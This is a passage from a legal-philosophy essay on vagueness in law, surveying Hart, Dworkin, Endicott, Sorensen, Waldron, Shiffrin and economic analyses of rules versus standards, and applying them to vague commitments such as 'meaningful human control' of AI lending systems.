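When a word is unclear, judges usually look for guidance, such as analogy, before choosing freely. Endicott thinks the most we can say about how vague words work is that they apply to things sufficiently similar to standard examples. Burr's coop had wheels and was behind a tractor, like a farm trailer, but it carried no load. Whether that is similar enough depends on why we are asking, so judges who use analogy must still consider the rule's purpose.

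Precedent and ordinary legal practice can rule out a decision that the word alone would allow. For example, a good advocate may know that courts never treat a certain kind of driving as careless, even though the word could fairly describe it. A vague law is therefore often less vague in court than its wording suggests. Courts can also replace a standard with a number. Endicott's article *Vagueness and Legal Theory* (1997) gives the example of a court that fixes how soon someone must act to have acted "within a reasonable time". Later litigants can look up the period, but the first one learns it too late to act on it.

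*Vagueness and Legal Theory* explains why the burden of proof does not mean that the person bringing a claim should lose every borderline case. The burden applies to facts, and in a borderline case the facts may not be in dispute. If a customer uses the lender's logs to prove that the reviewer spent 45 seconds on the file, she has proved all the relevant facts, but the court still does not know whether 45 seconds is enough. A legal system could presume that a promise has not been broken unless the breach is clear, but somebody would have to make that additional rule, and many legal systems may not have it.

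All these resources have limits. Hart noted that the canons of interpretation, the general rules for reading legal texts, can reduce uncertainty but not eliminate it, because they use general words that also need interpreting. The book *Vagueness in Law* (2000) extends the point beyond language to the other materials judges rely on. So a few cases will probably remain open after a judge has used all of them, which raises the question of what she is doing when she decides such a case.

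### Hart and the judge who chooses

Hart answered that the law leaves the judge discretion in such cases, and that she adds to the law when she uses it. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo had already written in 1921 of a penumbra "where controversy begins", and the legal scholar Glanville Williams had argued in the 1940s that judges make law there.

The complaint about liability after the event has more force on Hart's account than on the other main accounts. If the law did not settle whether the coop was a vehicle, Burr had no definite duty to fit pneumatic tyres, but the court treated him as though he did.

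*A Puzzle About Vagueness, Reasons, and Judicial Discretion* (Asgeirsson, 2022) distinguishes strong from weak retroactivity. Retroactivity is strong when a court convicts someone of an offence that was definitely not part of the law when she acted, and weak when what she did was borderline illegal at the time. In the strong case she can protest that she broke no law. Burr could say only that it was unsettled whether he had broken one, which is a weaker complaint. Legal systems sometimes accept even strong retroactivity. The United States has passed retroactive tax laws, and British judges sometimes change a common law rule that would lead to injustice, making conduct unlawful that was lawful at the time.

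Hart's judge also can't create liabilities on matters the law doesn't address. As Asgeirsson observes, council tax regulations neither require people to wash their cars nor permit them not to. That doesn't let an official decide either way about a dirty car. The judge has discretion in cases that a rule partly covers, so the person who loses has usually been acting close to a rule she could have read.

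### Fuller and the purpose of the rule

Hart assumes that we can separate clear cases from the penumbra before we ask what a rule is for. Fuller challenged this assumption with the example of a truck mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but a rule banning vehicles from a park may still not exclude it.

Endicott's discussion of *Garner v Burr* suggests that an ordinary lorry counts as a vehicle under the Road Traffic Act because the reasons for the Act plainly support counting it. If that is right, even easy cases involve judgment about purpose, though it may go unnoticed, and a judge who considers purpose in a hard case is not doing anything unusual.

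This seems to threaten the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's thesis that people can identify the law from social facts alone, such as what Parliament enacted, without arguing about what is good or right. Endicott defends a qualified version of the thesis in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The court had to decide what Parliament had prohibited, not whether towing a coop on iron wheels ought to be a crime. Deciding this took some evaluative judgment, but the question was still about something Parliament had done. The distinction seems sound, and it explains how a judge can rely on purpose without replacing Parliament's policy with her own.

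A rule's purpose may also weaken the complaint about unfair surprise. Burr could probably have guessed that a rule about pneumatic tyres was connected to the damage hard wheels do to roads. Anyone who had thought about that would have found the conviction less surprising than the dictionary definition alone suggests.

But considering purpose can also make rulings less predictable. A law often has more than one purpose, and the Lord Chief Justice mentioned road surfaces as only one of various reasons for the tyre rules. Purpose can also raise doubt about a case that seems settled, as it does with Fuller's truck. A company that promised "meaningful human control" would benefit from knowing the purpose only if it could find out which purpose a court would use.

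### Dworkin and the answer already there

Dworkin denied that judges have to make the kind of choice Hart described, except perhaps very rarely. He thought the law includes the principles that best fit and justify a community's legal practice as a whole, as well as the rules somebody has laid down, and that a judge can reason from these principles to an answer when the words do not settle the case. A Dworkinian judge in Burr's case would ask which reading made better sense of British law overall, given its aims of providing fair warning and protecting the roads. If that reading meant a conviction, then on Dworkin's view Burr was already liable when he set off, and the court only discovered that he was.

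In his best-known argument against Hart, Dworkin accused him of thinking that lawyers can use legal words meaningfully only if they share tests for applying them. If that were so, two lawyers who applied different tests would not actually disagree, because they would mean different things by the same word. Where the shared tests gave no answer, there would be no law to disagree about. The outcome of *Garner v Burr* would then depend on whether English speakers in 1951 were inclined to call a wheeled coop a vehicle.

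Endicott agrees that this picture is absurd, since a survey of speakers can't answer the question the court had a duty to decide. But he denies that Hart was committed to it. The magistrates and the appeal judges all knew what "vehicle" means, and disagreed about what Parliament had done by using the word in that Act. People can sincerely disagree about this, as they can about what someone meant by an instruction. So deep disagreement among lawyers is compatible with Hart's view and does not show that there is always a right answer.

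Dworkin also argued that a legal system could remove the indeterminacy of vague statutes by adopting a rule for reading them. For example, the rule could be that a statute applies only where it is true that its terms are met. Every borderline case would then have the same right answer: the statute does not apply. *Vagueness and Legal Theory* objects that theories of this kind can't cope with higher-order vagueness. It is sometimes unclear whether a case is borderline at all, and the rule gives no answer there.

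Even if Dworkin was right that borderline cases have right answers, somebody who loses one may still be able to complain that she could not have known she was liable, though not that she wasn't liable when she acted. The magistrates heard both sides and, according to the appeal court, still got the answer wrong. It seems a lot to expect Burr to have got it right when he drove his tractor.

Asgeirsson knows of no legal theorist other than Dworkin who denies that judges may reason either way in a substantial group of borderline cases.

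### Endicott and the duty to settle disputes

Lawyers commonly say that courts have two basic duties, to apply the law and to treat like cases alike. Endicott argues that vagueness makes it impossible always to fulfil both. In his example of a million rave organizers, each playing music imperceptibly quieter than the last, the judge has to convict one organizer and acquit the next.

Endicott admits that her choice would be arbitrary in three familiar senses: the law does not constrain it, it treats nearly identical people differently, and the organizers cannot predict it. But he thinks a decision violates the rule of law only if it is also arbitrary in a further sense, by departing from the reasons behind the law. Judges who take bribes or convict out of prejudice depart from those reasons, but a judge who honestly settles a question the law left open does not.

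He also thinks that settling disputes is a duty in its own right. Suppose a libel victim has a legal right to substantial damages, and the law is no more specific than that. A court that ordered the defendant to pay "substantial damages" would state the law correctly but fail to do its job, because the parties need a figure. The need to settle disputes also helps explain why appeal courts have an odd number of judges and decide by majority.

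A legal system should limit how much review it offers because disputes need to end. In 1616, England's Court of Chancery claimed it could stop people from enforcing judgments of the King's Bench, and the King's Bench claimed it could act against anyone who questioned its judgments in another court. If both had been right, a determined litigant could have gone back and forth between them forever. Endicott thinks such a system, though it would leave every decision open to review, would be further from the rule of law than one with a final court.

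Endicott argues that a judge should keep looking for reasons rather than toss a coin, because with a single case in front of her she may never be sure that the law favours neither side. Borderline cases have no sharp boundary, so an argument she has not yet considered might still decide the matter. The habit of looking for reasons also protects against corruption and prejudice, and she would weaken it by giving up whenever a case looked close.

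This explains why a judge has to decide, but not why she should decide against the defendant. An acquittal would have settled Burr's case just as finally as the conviction did, without imposing a liability he might not have had. The court needed a further reason to justify convicting him, and the one it gave was protecting the roads.

### Do judges have to lie?

Sorensen, who believes that vague words have hidden boundaries, has raised a different problem about such verdicts. He argues that a judge who decides a borderline case has to be insincere. Lanius sets the argument out in steps, which would run as follows for Burr if his coop was an absolute borderline case, one that no further inquiry could settle:

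1. The coop is an absolute borderline case of a vehicle.
2. Nobody can know whether an absolute borderline case of a vehicle is a vehicle.
3. So the judge cannot know that the coop is a vehicle.
4. In her verdict, the judge asserts that the coop is a vehicle.
5. Since she cannot know this, she does not believe it.
6. She intends other people to believe it.
7. Anyone who asserts something she does not believe, intending others to believe it, is lying.
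8. So the judge is lying.

The fifth step looks weak because people believe plenty of things they can't know. Lanius defends it by arguing that judges should hold themselves to a higher standard. A judge who has tried hard but failed to find out whether the coop is a vehicle should not believe that it is.

Sorensen does not blame the judges, because he thinks their duty to be decisive outweighs their duty to be sincere, though it leaves them with guilt and regret. He returned to the subject in "How Vagueness Makes Judges Lie", a chapter of *Vagueness and Law*.

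In *May Judges Sometimes Lie?*, Glenn (2007) disputes the definition in step 7. He thinks liars say the opposite of what they know, or think they know, and a judge in a borderline case has no such knowledge to contradict. At worst she gives a false impression of how sure she is, which Glenn calls bullshitting, a term he borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Lanius finds it only slightly more plausible that judges systematically bullshit than that they systematically lie.

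He prefers to reject step 4. A verdict doesn't only describe something; it also declares a person guilty or liable, and in a hard case it may create new law for later courts to follow. Sorensen had anticipated a reply like this, based on the philosopher J. L. Austin's work on utterances that do things, such as appointing somebody to a post. In Glenn's account, Sorensen answers that this gives the law a "double system of bookkeeping", with an official finding on one side and what really happened on the other. The finding may be valid as an official act, but in his view it does not answer the question of whether the coop was a vehicle.

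Lanius seems to have the stronger argument, because a court can decide a case without pretending that the word's meaning settled it. The court can say that existing law did not settle the matter and give its reasons for extending the word, and the judge may fully believe those reasons.

Sorensen's argument does apply to judges' tendency to write as though the law required their decision. The Lord Chief Justice, for example, said that the magistrates "ought to have found that this poultry shed was a vehicle". If the law was open, he overstated his case, but that need not have been a lie, since he probably believed it. The legal scholar Scott Altman has argued that judges should be candid but not too introspective. In his view, they should never knowingly give reasons that do not persuade them, but they need not search their minds for self-deception. Lanius thinks vagueness may require some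 of this restraint. The restraint does not help the losing party, who might prefer to be told plainly that the judge had a choice.

### "With all deliberate speed"

Sorensen's second argument is that vagueness has no function in law:

1. Vagueness is ignorance.
2. Ignorance has no relevant function in law.
3. So vagueness has no relevant function in law.

He accepts that lawmakers use unclear words for good reasons. A ban on "reckless driving" saves them from listing every dangerous manoeuvre. But he thinks the benefit comes entirely from relative borderline cases, which a court can settle correctly once it has the details. He considers absolute borderline cases a useless by-product. He also notes that when lawyers use them as loopholes, those responsible for the public good generally try to stop it.

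Most theorists of vagueness would reject the first premise because they think there is no hidden fact to be ignorant of. The second premise is not true of every kind of ignorance. Lanius mentions anonymous job applications, where employers choose more fairly because they don't know the applicant's name or age. He concedes that this example hardly helps, since somebody could easily supply the missing facts.

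His main counterexample is one Sorensen had used himself. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court ruled that state laws setting up separate public schools for black and white pupils were unconstitutional. The following year it had to say how quickly schools must integrate, and it chose the words "with all deliberate speed". Chief Justice Earl Warren later explained that there were so many obstacles to an immediate solution that the best the Court could hope for was "a progression of action".

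Sorensen reads the Court as leaving relative borderline cases to later judges, who would know more about each district. Lanius replies that if those were the only unclear cases, each would have had one correct answer, which the Court could in theory have worked out in advance. Conservative schools could then have integrated at exactly the slowest lawful speed. Because the phrase also had absolute borderline cases, it left some questions truly open and gave schools and judges room to respond to unforeseen events.

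This reply is only partly convincing. In 1955 nobody could know what obstacles a particular district would meet, so the Court had a reason to wait even if every case would eventually have had one correct answer. A school board that wanted to delay could probably exploit an open-ended phrase at least as much as a hidden deadline.

Asgeirsson made a better reply in 2012, which Lanius summarizes. Put in terms of delegation, Sorensen's argument is that a lawmaker should delegate a decision only to someone better placed to find the answer, and that in an absolute borderline case nobody is. Asgeirsson agrees that nobody can find the answer, but replies that the judge in such a case is asking whether the coop should count as a vehicle, not whether it is one. She may be better placed to decide that than Parliament was.

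To settle the point in advance, Parliament would have had to consider coops, ploughs, sledges and anything else a farmer might tow, while the appeal court had to consider only one coop and knew what its wheels were made of. Vague words therefore save lawmakers time, and Lanius adds that they also let lawmakers avoid setting exact thresholds that nobody could justify. The same reasoning supports letting a regulator decide what counts as human control of an AI system after seeing how people use the system.

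These benefits go mainly to lawmakers and the public. The person whose case comes up first bears much of the burden, so one could argue that he should always win.

### A reason nobody can know

In 2022 Asgeirsson found what looks like a proof that he should. It starts from the plausible idea that a fact can be a reason for someone to act only if it is possible to know it. Suppose that somebody owns a half-converted barn, and that it is a borderline case of a "dwelling", the word that decides who pays council tax. The reasoning goes like this:

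1. If the barn is a dwelling, that fact is the owner's legal reason to pay.
2. Nobody can know whether the barn is a dwelling.
3. A fact that nobody can know is not a reason for anyone to act.
4. So the owner has no legal reason to pay.
5. People break a legal rule only by acting against a reason that the rule gives them.
6. So an owner who does not pay breaks no rule, and the court has to find in her favour.

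Yet nearly all legal theorists think that the court may decide such a case either way. Asgeirsson points out that the third step requires only some link between reasons and what an ideally placed person could find out. If the reasoning is sound, it proves the fourth step of the argument from borderline cases for tax law and contracts as much as for promises about AI.

Asgeirsson accepts that an owner who knows her barn is a borderline case may have a reason to pay to be safe, since the council may pursue her, but he doubts that this reason is a legal one. He imagines a woman who promises a stranger ten dollars if the next man she sees is bald, and then sees a man who is borderline bald. If the stranger threatens her, she has a reason to hand over the money, but that reason does not come from her promise. Similarly, the owner's fear of a court case is a reason to pay, but ignoring it is not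 what would make her a tax evader.

In the solution he finds most attractive, Asgeirsson separates the reasons people really have from the reasons they have from the law's point of view, and requires only the former to be knowable. A tax rule that gives the owner a reason she could never know is then defective, because it fails to guide her, but it may still apply to her. He also suggests borrowing an unusual theory of vagueness, on which it is unsettled whether anybody can know that the barn is a dwelling. The rule's failure to guide her is then only partial. He thinks this fits the common view that secret and retroactive laws are worse than vague ones.

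If Asgeirsson is right, the critic has identified a real drawback of enforcing vague commitments in borderline cases. A court should weigh it, but it does not justify ruling for the defendant in every such case.

### The benefit of the doubt

Criminal courts have a traditional rule for taking the consequences into account, which American lawyers call the rule of lenity. If a court cannot tell whether a criminal statute covers what the defendant did, it should read the statute in his favour. A strict version of the rule would have supported the magistrates who acquitted Burr.

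According to Asgeirsson, many criminal systems lack the rule, courts that have it often do not apply it, and similar rules are extremely rare outside criminal law. He takes this as a sign that legal systems do not treat judicial discretion as a bad thing. A critic could answer that it shows only that they give little weight to fair warning. In criminal cases the critic may be right, because the state loses little by letting one farmer go and writing a clearer rule for the next.

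Private disputes are different because favouring the defendant harms the claimant. If the law doesn't settle the case and the court finds for the lender, the customer gets no remedy, though her claim to one was as good as the lender's claim to be left alone. Whoever loses can say that the court settled the law after the event. A regulator's fine falls between criminal and private cases. It punishes, as a criminal court does, so a company whose conduct was merely debatable has a fair argument for leniency, but it can't expect leniency when a customer sues over a vague promise in a contract.

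## Whether a vague standard can guide conduct

The third step of the argument from borderline cases is that an adjudicator can fairly enforce a commitment only if the people it binds can know beforehand whether it applies. One reason to believe this is Raz's argument in "The Rule of Law and Its Virtue" (1977) that people can obey the law only if they can use it to guide their conduct, and that laws should therefore be public, prospective and clear. A vague law is likely to confuse at least some people who try to follow it.

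The political philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that vague laws restrict freedom. People can't tell exactly what they are free to do, and a reasonable fear of punishment keeps them from doing things the law may well allow. Vagueness can therefore do harm even if prosecutors never charge anyone. A lender that doesn't know how much review counts as "meaningful" might give up an AI system it could lawfully have kept.

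These arguments show that vagueness has drawbacks, but they don't establish the third step. Raz himself thought that some vagueness was unavoidable and that officials should have some discretion. To rule out fair enforcement, the critic has to claim that people can't guide their conduct by a limit if they can't tell where it lies. The legal philosopher Waldron (2011) rejects that claim in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, using an old Ohio speeding law as his main example.

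### A reasonable speed in Fairport

On 2 August 1915, E. E. Schaeffer killed Adelbert Chaky, a boy under three, while driving through Fairport, Ohio. The prosecution said Schaeffer was driving at 25 to 30 miles an hour on the left side of a street where many children were playing, but he said he was driving at eight. A jury convicted him of manslaughter, which under state law included killing someone unintentionally while breaking another law.

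Schaeffer might have broken two Ohio speed laws. One set limits of 8 miles an hour in business and closely built-up districts, 15 in the rest of a town and 20 outside it. The other forbade driving faster than was "reasonable or proper", given the width of the road and the traffic on it, or in a way that endangered anyone. The trial judge made the prosecutors choose between the two, and they chose the vague one. Schaeffer's lawyers argued that no driver could know what it prohibited, and that two juries might judge the same speed differently.

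In *State v. Schaeffer* (1917), Judge Wanamaker, writing for the Ohio Supreme Court, upheld both the law and the conviction. He pointed out that criminal law already relied on the word "reasonable". Juries decide whether there is a reasonable doubt, and whether someone who killed in self-defence had reasonable grounds to think he was in danger. The comparison with reasonable doubt is weak, since nobody plans their conduct around it. Self-defence is a much closer comparison, because a man who thinks he is under attack has to judge his own grounds on the spot, and a jury may later convict him of murder if he judges badly.

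Wanamaker's better argument was that because traffic on a street keeps changing, a fixed limit that was safe in every situation would have to suit the worst one, when even six or eight miles an hour can be dangerous. Schaeffer's defence illustrates this, since eight miles an hour was within the strictest of the fixed limits but may still be too fast for driving into a group of small children.

He also wrote that careful drivers had no reason to fear the law, while the "speed-maniac needs to be kept in fear of it". This reads almost like a reply to Rawls, but it doesn't address his objection that careful people can't be sure a jury will agree they were careful.

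Nebraska's supreme court had upheld a similar law, but courts in Georgia and Texas had ruled against such laws. The Ohio court wasn't entirely consistent. It held that any juror understands "reasonable", and so overruled an appeal court that wanted the trial judge to define the offence more closely. But it then said the judge should have told the jury to compare Schaeffer with an ordinarily prudent driver. If the prosecution was right about Schaeffer's speed, his was also a clear case, so it gives little help in judging someone who drove down High Street at twelve miles an hour.

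The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4511.21 Speed limits* (2017) still uses "reasonable or proper" and combines it with a list of speeds that are lawful unless the circumstances show otherwise.

### Knowing what to do and knowing the limit

Waldron thinks a law like Ohio's guides people by directing their own practical reasoning. A driver who turns into High Street and sees children in the road can work out that he has to slow down without knowing the exact speed at which a jury would convict him. In Waldron's view, this respects people's dignity and capacity to act for reasons as much as a numerical limit does, though in a different way.

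This reply rests on a distinction he drew in 1994. People need to know what the law requires of them, which may not be the same as knowing exactly how far they can go before they break it. The third step of the argument conflates the two. A lender whose reviewers read every file and check the system's reasons can be confident that it is keeping its promise of meaningful control, even if it can't know whether it would still be doing so at 45 seconds a file.

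The burden of keeping a safe distance from an unclear limit depends on the activity. A driver loses a minute or two, and a lender pays more in wages. Somebody who wants to publish an attack on the government may have to leave out the very thing they wanted to say, and Rawls's worry about fear is strongest in this case.

The reply also works better for some words than for others. "Reasonable" points the driver towards what he should care about, and "meaningful" does this to some extent for the lender. "Autonomy" mostly doesn't do this for an engineer, who can read that a law covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" without learning what to aim for.

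### Unclear on purpose

The philosopher Shiffrin, in *Inducing Moral Deliberation* (2010), goes further and argues that some unclarity in the law is good for people. They can follow a precise rule without thinking, but they must consider how a deal looks to the other side when they have to act in "good faith" or avoid "unconscionable" terms. She thinks people need regular practice at this. They also help to make the law when they interpret a standard, because judges may later take account of how people understand it.

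One of Shiffrin's examples is the Shared Space movement in road design. Its founder, Hans Monderman, believed that too many traffic rules made drivers less considerate. Some European villages removed their signs, road markings and humps, and speeds and the severity of accidents fell. Shiffrin considers the example only partly apt, because these drivers are thinking harder about safety, not about morality. She also describes a precise rule that people can't apply directly. California forbids driving with more than 0.08% alcohol in the blood, but few drivers own a breathalyser, so a driver leaving a bar has to judge whether she has drunk a reasonable amount.

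Shiffrin argues that even people who only want to predict how an honest judge would apply "good faith" usually have to work out what good faith requires. She thinks this holds for companies too, because managers and their lawyers have to discuss what is fair when no precedent settles the question.

She thinks the complaint about fair warning assumes that law is written for the "bad man" imagined by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wants to know only what penalty his conduct will bring. People need enough notice to avoid doing wrong, but in her view nobody is entitled to know the exact penalty in advance.

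Shiffrin prefers clear rules to standards where officials are likely to abuse their power, where uncertainty would scare people away from something valuable such as speech, and where people tend to judge badly because they want a particular answer. Her example of the last is the age of consent. She also thinks people may need specific guidance while moral expectations are changing, as many did when sexual harassment law was new.

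Some of these exceptions seem to fit AI developers rather well. A company racing to release a model strongly wants to find its own oversight adequate, and there is little settled practice to correct it. So one could accept everything Shiffrin says about standards and still want specific rules for such a company, at least for some years.

### When a number is arbitrary

Precise rules can also be unfair. Endicott argues that a precise rule can be arbitrary because it can depart from the reasons behind the law. For example, a law against leaving children under eleven at home alone would punish some parents who left a sensible ten-year-old, while allowing others to leave an eleven-year-old who couldn't cope.

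*How to Do Things with Standards* (Waldron, 2015) makes a similar point about the US Constitution's requirement that a president be at least 35. The age 35 is no more special than 36 or 34 and a half, but we want a bright line, and anyone can check a birth certificate.

A rule requiring at least 30 seconds for each loan review would be easy to check, but a reviewer could satisfy it without exercising any control, by leaving each file open for 30 seconds without reading it. Still, a lender that broke the rule would have known beforehand what it required. Endicott's argument shows that the drawbacks of precision can outweigh its benefits, but someone judged under a vague standard can still object that they had no number to go by.

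### When both sides judge alike

Legislators who write a rule make the value judgments in advance, but Waldron says that those who write a standard leave some of them to be made "downstream on the streets or in the courtroom". A driver, for example, has to decide how to act under the standard, and a jury may later disagree with that decision.

Waldron (2016), in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, defends standards that use words such as "reasonable" and "excessive", though he doesn't count these words as vague in the philosopher's sense. He thinks they allow law to be thoughtful and may respect people's intelligence more than precise words do. The main limit he sees is that it may be hard to align the way people apply such a word to themselves with the way police, officials and judges apply it to them afterwards. Standards work best where there is substantial reason to expect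 the two to match, and worst where there is good reason to expect that they won't. A match is harder to achieve in a plural society, where some people find a punishment cruel that others find entirely appropriate, and a person may have no way to tell which group will judge him.

By this test, Fairport may be a weaker example than it looks. Wanamaker put the number of cars in Ohio at over 300,000, or about one for every 17 of the state's five million people. Many jurors must have known traffic mainly as pedestrians. Wanamaker also estimated that tyrants, fools or incompetents drove at least 30,000 of those cars. A careful motorist could reasonably have wondered how such a court would judge his driving.

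Whether a company and its regulator interpret a vague standard the same way probably depends on how much experience they share. People reviewed loan files for decades before AI, so a bank examiner and a credit manager are likely to have similar ideas of what reviewing one involves. But if a company lets an AI agent run its purchasing overnight and promises that a manager will keep meaningful control, the company and its regulator may have no common examples to start from, and they could disagree in good faith about what the promise requires.

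The lender and the regulator also have different interests. The lender saves money on every second it cuts from a review. The regulator gets none of that saving but takes some of the blame if customers suffer. The regulator also judges the check after the harm has happened, so a 20-second check that caused no trouble on ten thousand files will look careless if one more file leads to harm that reaches the newspapers.

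This suggests a weaker version of the third step. As far as fairness goes, it seems right to me only if we read it from the company's side, as requiring that the company be able to find an affordable way to comply that it has good reason to think the regulator will accept. The lender can meet this condition by paying for long reviews, but the purchasing company may not be able to.

### Paying for clarity now or later

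*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyzes the choice between the two in economic terms. It defines a law as a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act, and as a standard if a court settles it afterwards. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to investigate the subject first. A standard costs more to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to work out what a court would decide, and the court then has to decide it.

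The choice therefore depends a good deal on how often the question comes up. Suppose, with invented figures, that it would cost $2 million to find out how much review a loan refusal needs and write the answer into a rule. Each time a lender sets up a review process, following the rule costs it $5,000 in advice, while predicting how a court would read "meaningful" costs $25,000. The rule saves $20,000 a time, so it pays for itself after

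2,000,000 / (25,000 − 5,000) = 100 decisions.

If thousands of lenders review much the same kind of refusal, they should have a rule, but a standard is probably cheaper when only three companies in the world run a certain kind of system. For AI, how long a rule stays correct also matters. A rule about a type of system that developers replace every few months may be out of date before anyone has applied it a hundred times.

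Kaplow separates this question from how simple a law should be. Wanamaker's objection to a fixed speed limit is an objection to its simplicity. Ohio could have written a long table of speeds for each road width and traffic density, which would have been flexible and precise, though tedious to learn. This supports Lanius's suspicion that people often credit vagueness with benefits that come from something else.

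### Too much care or too little

Rawls expected vague laws to make people too cautious. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that vague laws can also make people too careless. In an example with invented numbers, a lender pays its reviewer $1 a minute, and longer reviews mean fewer wrongful refusals. Customers always sue if a wrongful refusal harms them, and if the court finds the review too short, the lender pays for all the harm. The last three columns give the lender's expected cost per file, with the chance of losing in court in brackets.

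| Review | Reviewer's time | Expected harm | Time plus harm | Known 6-minute minimum | Fairly vague standard | Very vague standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | $2 | $20.00 | $22.00 | $22.00 (100%) | $22.00 (100%) | $12.80 (54%) |
| 4 min | $4 | $11.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 (100%) | $13.90 (90%) | $9.72 (52%) |
| 6 min | $6 | $8.00 | $14.00 | $6.00 (0%) | $10.00 (50%) | $10.00 (50%) |
| 8 min | $8 | $7.00 | $15.00 | $8.00 (0%) | $8.70 (10%) | $11.36 (48%) |
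| 10 min | $10 | $6.50 | $16.50 | $10.00 (0%) | $10.00 (0%) | $12.99 (46%) |

Six minutes is best overall because the total of time and harm is lowest there. If the lender knows that six minutes is the legal minimum, it chooses six. Under the fairly vague standard it chooses eight, because two more minutes cut its chance of losing in court from 50% to 10%. Under the very vague standard the court's decision is close to a coin toss. Extra care hardly improves the lender's chances, and the lender often escapes paying for the harm, so it chooses four.

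In the general model, *x* measures how careless the defendant is, *L*(*x*) is the expected harm, *F*(*x*) is the chance that a court finds that much carelessness unlawful, and *x*\* is the best level for society. A prime marks the rate at which a quantity rises with *x*. At *x*\*, the defendant's gain from being slightly more careless is

[1 − *F*(*x*\*)] *L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*) *L*(*x*\*).

The defendant takes too little care if the extra harm it can expect not to pay for outweighs the increase in its chance of having to pay for all the harm, and too much care if the reverse is true.

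A court's errors don't cancel out even when it is as likely to be too strict as too lenient. In both of the vague columns, the chances are symmetrical around six minutes, yet the lender still moves away from six.

The effect of a vague standard also depends on how damages are measured. If a losing defendant pays only for the harm beyond what lawful conduct would have caused, a slight breach costs it almost nothing, and Calfee and Craswell find that uncertainty then leads only to too little care. If it pays for all the harm, a dislike of risk pushes it towards more care. Their results also count against the usual advice to raise penalties in proportion to the chance of escaping them. When defendants pay for all the harm, the right multiplier on damages is smaller than that advice implies and can even be less than one. A regulator that attaches very large fines to a vague standard may mostly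 make cautious companies more cautious.

Critics shouldn't blame vagueness for weak enforcement, which can undermine a precise rule too. If only one harmed customer in ten sued, a two-minute review would cost the lender $2 plus a tenth of $20, or $4 in all. Obeying a precise six-minute minimum would cost $6, so the lender would save money by breaking it.

The table also shows why a company might ask for a stricter law. The lender can do no better than $8.70 a file under the fairly vague standard, so it would be better off with a clear eight-minute minimum at $8. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, use a related argument to explain why large, well-advised corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules if they are clear. The critic is right that vagueness burdens companies that mean to comply, but they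 can partly price that burden, like other business risks, which makes it look less like an injustice.

### What people do with an unclear rule

People don't follow rules only out of self-interest. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports four series of online experiments with 14,034 participants and attributes conformity to four factors: respect for rules as such, incentives, social expectations and concern for other people. A vague rule could weaken some of these even if the penalty stayed the same.

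Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, gave 3,226 American online workers rules that cost them money to follow. Participants complied substantially less when a rule was unclear, and also when they saw somebody else bend or break it. Seeing somebody comply did not increase compliance. An unclear rule combined with a bad example had about the same effect as either alone, which suggests that many people comply until they have an excuse not to. Participants also disapproved less of bending a rule when it was unclear.

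Shiffrin hopes that people will respond to unclear law by thinking harder about what they owe each other, but many participants in these experiments seem to have thought about what they could get away with. She was writing about people who try in good faith to comply, so the experiments don't refute her, but they show how much her argument depends on that good faith.

A 2018 experiment used a more ordinary task, in which participants edited a document with either general or detailed instructions. The experimenters also varied whether the instructions mentioned good faith and whether anyone would review the work. Detailed instructions led to better performance than a vague standard where people needed guidance, as they did in editing.

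A 2024 experiment gives some support to Shiffrin's suspicion of rules. Participants divided money with another person. They didn't know all the payoffs at first but could look them up. Those given an authoritative norm followed it, whatever it was, without looking up information that people thought important when there was no norm. A loan reviewer required to spend at least 30 seconds on a file might likewise stop asking herself whether she has understood it.

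All of these participants were individuals playing for small stakes. A company has lawyers and will deal with its regulator again, which might make it more careful, but it also has far more to gain from interpreting a promise in its own favor. Even if companies exploit unclear promises as readily as these participants did, enforcement wouldn't be unfair to them. A company can reasonably complain that it lacked fair warning only if it honestly tried to comply and its regulator interpreted the promise differently.

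## When courts strike down a law for vagueness

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, American courts can strike down a law they find too vague, so that nobody can enforce it even against people who plainly did what it forbids. If the argument from borderline cases against vague AI commitments were sound, judges would have to strike down almost every statute. They seldom use the doctrine, and usually only when a law has some fault besides borderline cases.

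US courts strike down vague laws under the Constitution's ban on taking anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court said that a criminal law violates this ban if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or if it is so lacking in standards that it invites arbitrary enforcement. The third step of the argument from borderline cases resembles the fair notice requirement but is stricter, because the Court has never required that people be able to tell in every case whether a law applies.

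### Annoying people on the sidewalk

In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made contractors on public works pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality". Those who paid less risked a fine or prison. But employers in any area paid a range of wages for the same work, and the law didn't say which was the current rate or how far the locality extended. The Court objected that "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". Borderline cases were only part of the problem, because a contractor who knew every wage in the county still couldn't tell whether he had to match the lowest, the highest or the average.

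Cincinnati made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a manner "annoying to persons passing by". In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the Court pointed out that conduct that annoys some people does not annoy others. People on the sidewalk therefore had to guess what would annoy strangers. In the Court's view, the ordinance set no standard at all, unlike laws that set an imprecise but comprehensible one. A requirement to drive at a "reasonable" speed, for example, is imprecise, but a driver knows to consider the road and any children playing in it.

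The Court worried more about arbitrary enforcement in two cases about people who were out in public without an obvious reason. Jacksonville, Florida, had an ordinance against "rogues and vagabonds", "habitual loafers" and people who strolled about "without any lawful purpose or object", among many others. Police used it to arrest two black men and two white women who were driving to a nightclub together, and charged them with "prowling by auto". The Court struck down the ordinance in *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), objecting that so many innocent people fitted these descriptions that the police could arrest almost anyone they liked. Much of this problem came from the ordinance's breadth rather than its vagueness.

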